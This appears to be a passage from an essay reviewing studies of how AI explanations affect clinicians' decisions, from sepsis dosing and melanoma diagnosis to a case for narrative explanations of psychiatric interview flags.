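*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Nicolson and colleagues' results. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's explained suggestions. However, Nicolson and colleagues compared opinions with changes in accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues compared them with how close the doctors'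 doses were to the AI's. A doctor can find an explanation useful because it reveals a reason to ignore the advice.

The explanations in the sepsis study listed the importance of each feature, so they were closer to a SHAP bar plot than to a narrative. Adding them to the AI's suggestion had no detectable effect on prescriptions. Compared with doses chosen without advice, the suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85. Hur and colleagues, by contrast, found that SHAP raised acceptance. They measured how far each clinician moved from their own first decision, which can reveal smaller effects than a comparison between groups. Several of the intensive-care doctors in the sepsis study also said the listed features did not seem medically plausible, which would make any explanation less persuasive. Sepsis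 treatment has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment can't show whether any of the changes were improvements.

Most research on clinicians measures only their opinions. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of explainable clinical systems, each typically involving fewer than 25 clinicians. They classified clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 evaluations, neutral in 11 and negative in none. If clinicians rate almost every explanation positively or neutrally, a good rating is weak evidence that a particular display works.

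Some of the reviewed studies measured more than clinicians' opinions. In one, on neurological disorders, clinicians found decision trees the easiest explanation to understand, but higher ratings for explainability went with worse performance. In another, on dangerous heart rhythms, explanations made clinicians more confident but didn't change their decisions. In a third, doctors assessed the risk of complications after surgery more accurately after seeing a system's estimate and its top three reasons. They saw both together, so the improvement may have come from the estimate alone.

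The best evidence that explanations themselves can improve accuracy comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024). In that study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin images more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. The size of the improvement was unrelated to their experience.

An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), tested 116 clinicians in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnoses, and with both diagnoses and explanations. Explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in accuracy. The explanations named the features that dermatologists look for and outlined them on the image. If the display in the 2024 study worked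 in a similar way, it may have succeeded because it gave experts specific claims they could check immediately.

### The case for narratives

Narratives can also make specific claims in ordinary clinical language, such as "She reports guilt at least once a week", which a clinician can check against the transcript without understanding SHAP. A bar of +1.3 beside "voices" can't be checked this way, and a reader who hasn't learned what SHAP averages over can't judge whether the value is reasonable.

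Narratives are also quick to grasp, although the evidence on speed is mixed. Participants in the X-ray study took an average of 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. For an interview, text would probably be faster than a heatmap, because a clinician can read a three-sentence paragraph much faster than a coloured transcript.

Clinicians may also use a narrative to question their own judgement. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), an interview study, a senior doctor said of a plausible explanation, "obviously I would have to rethink". A good system should prompt this response when the doctor has overlooked a symptom, but rethinking can lead to over-reliance when the doctor was right and the system is wrong.

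An explanation's effect therefore depends largely on whether the clinician already has an independent judgement. In Zewe's article, Xu says the doctors resisted because they had a diagnosis in mind and checked the AI against their training, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. A psychiatrist who has just conducted a PSYCHS interview is well placed to check a narrative, but a colleague who sees only the flag and the narrative is closer to a non-expert, despite their medical training.

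Even a careful check of a narrative's claims against the interview will miss a wrong prediction supported by true details, which is the problem the X-ray study exposed. The check will catch only invented details. If the narrative left out a patient's remark that she hears the voice only as she falls asleep, every sentence could pass the check and the flag could still be wrong. To find the mistake, the clinician would have to read the part of the interview that the narrative omitted.
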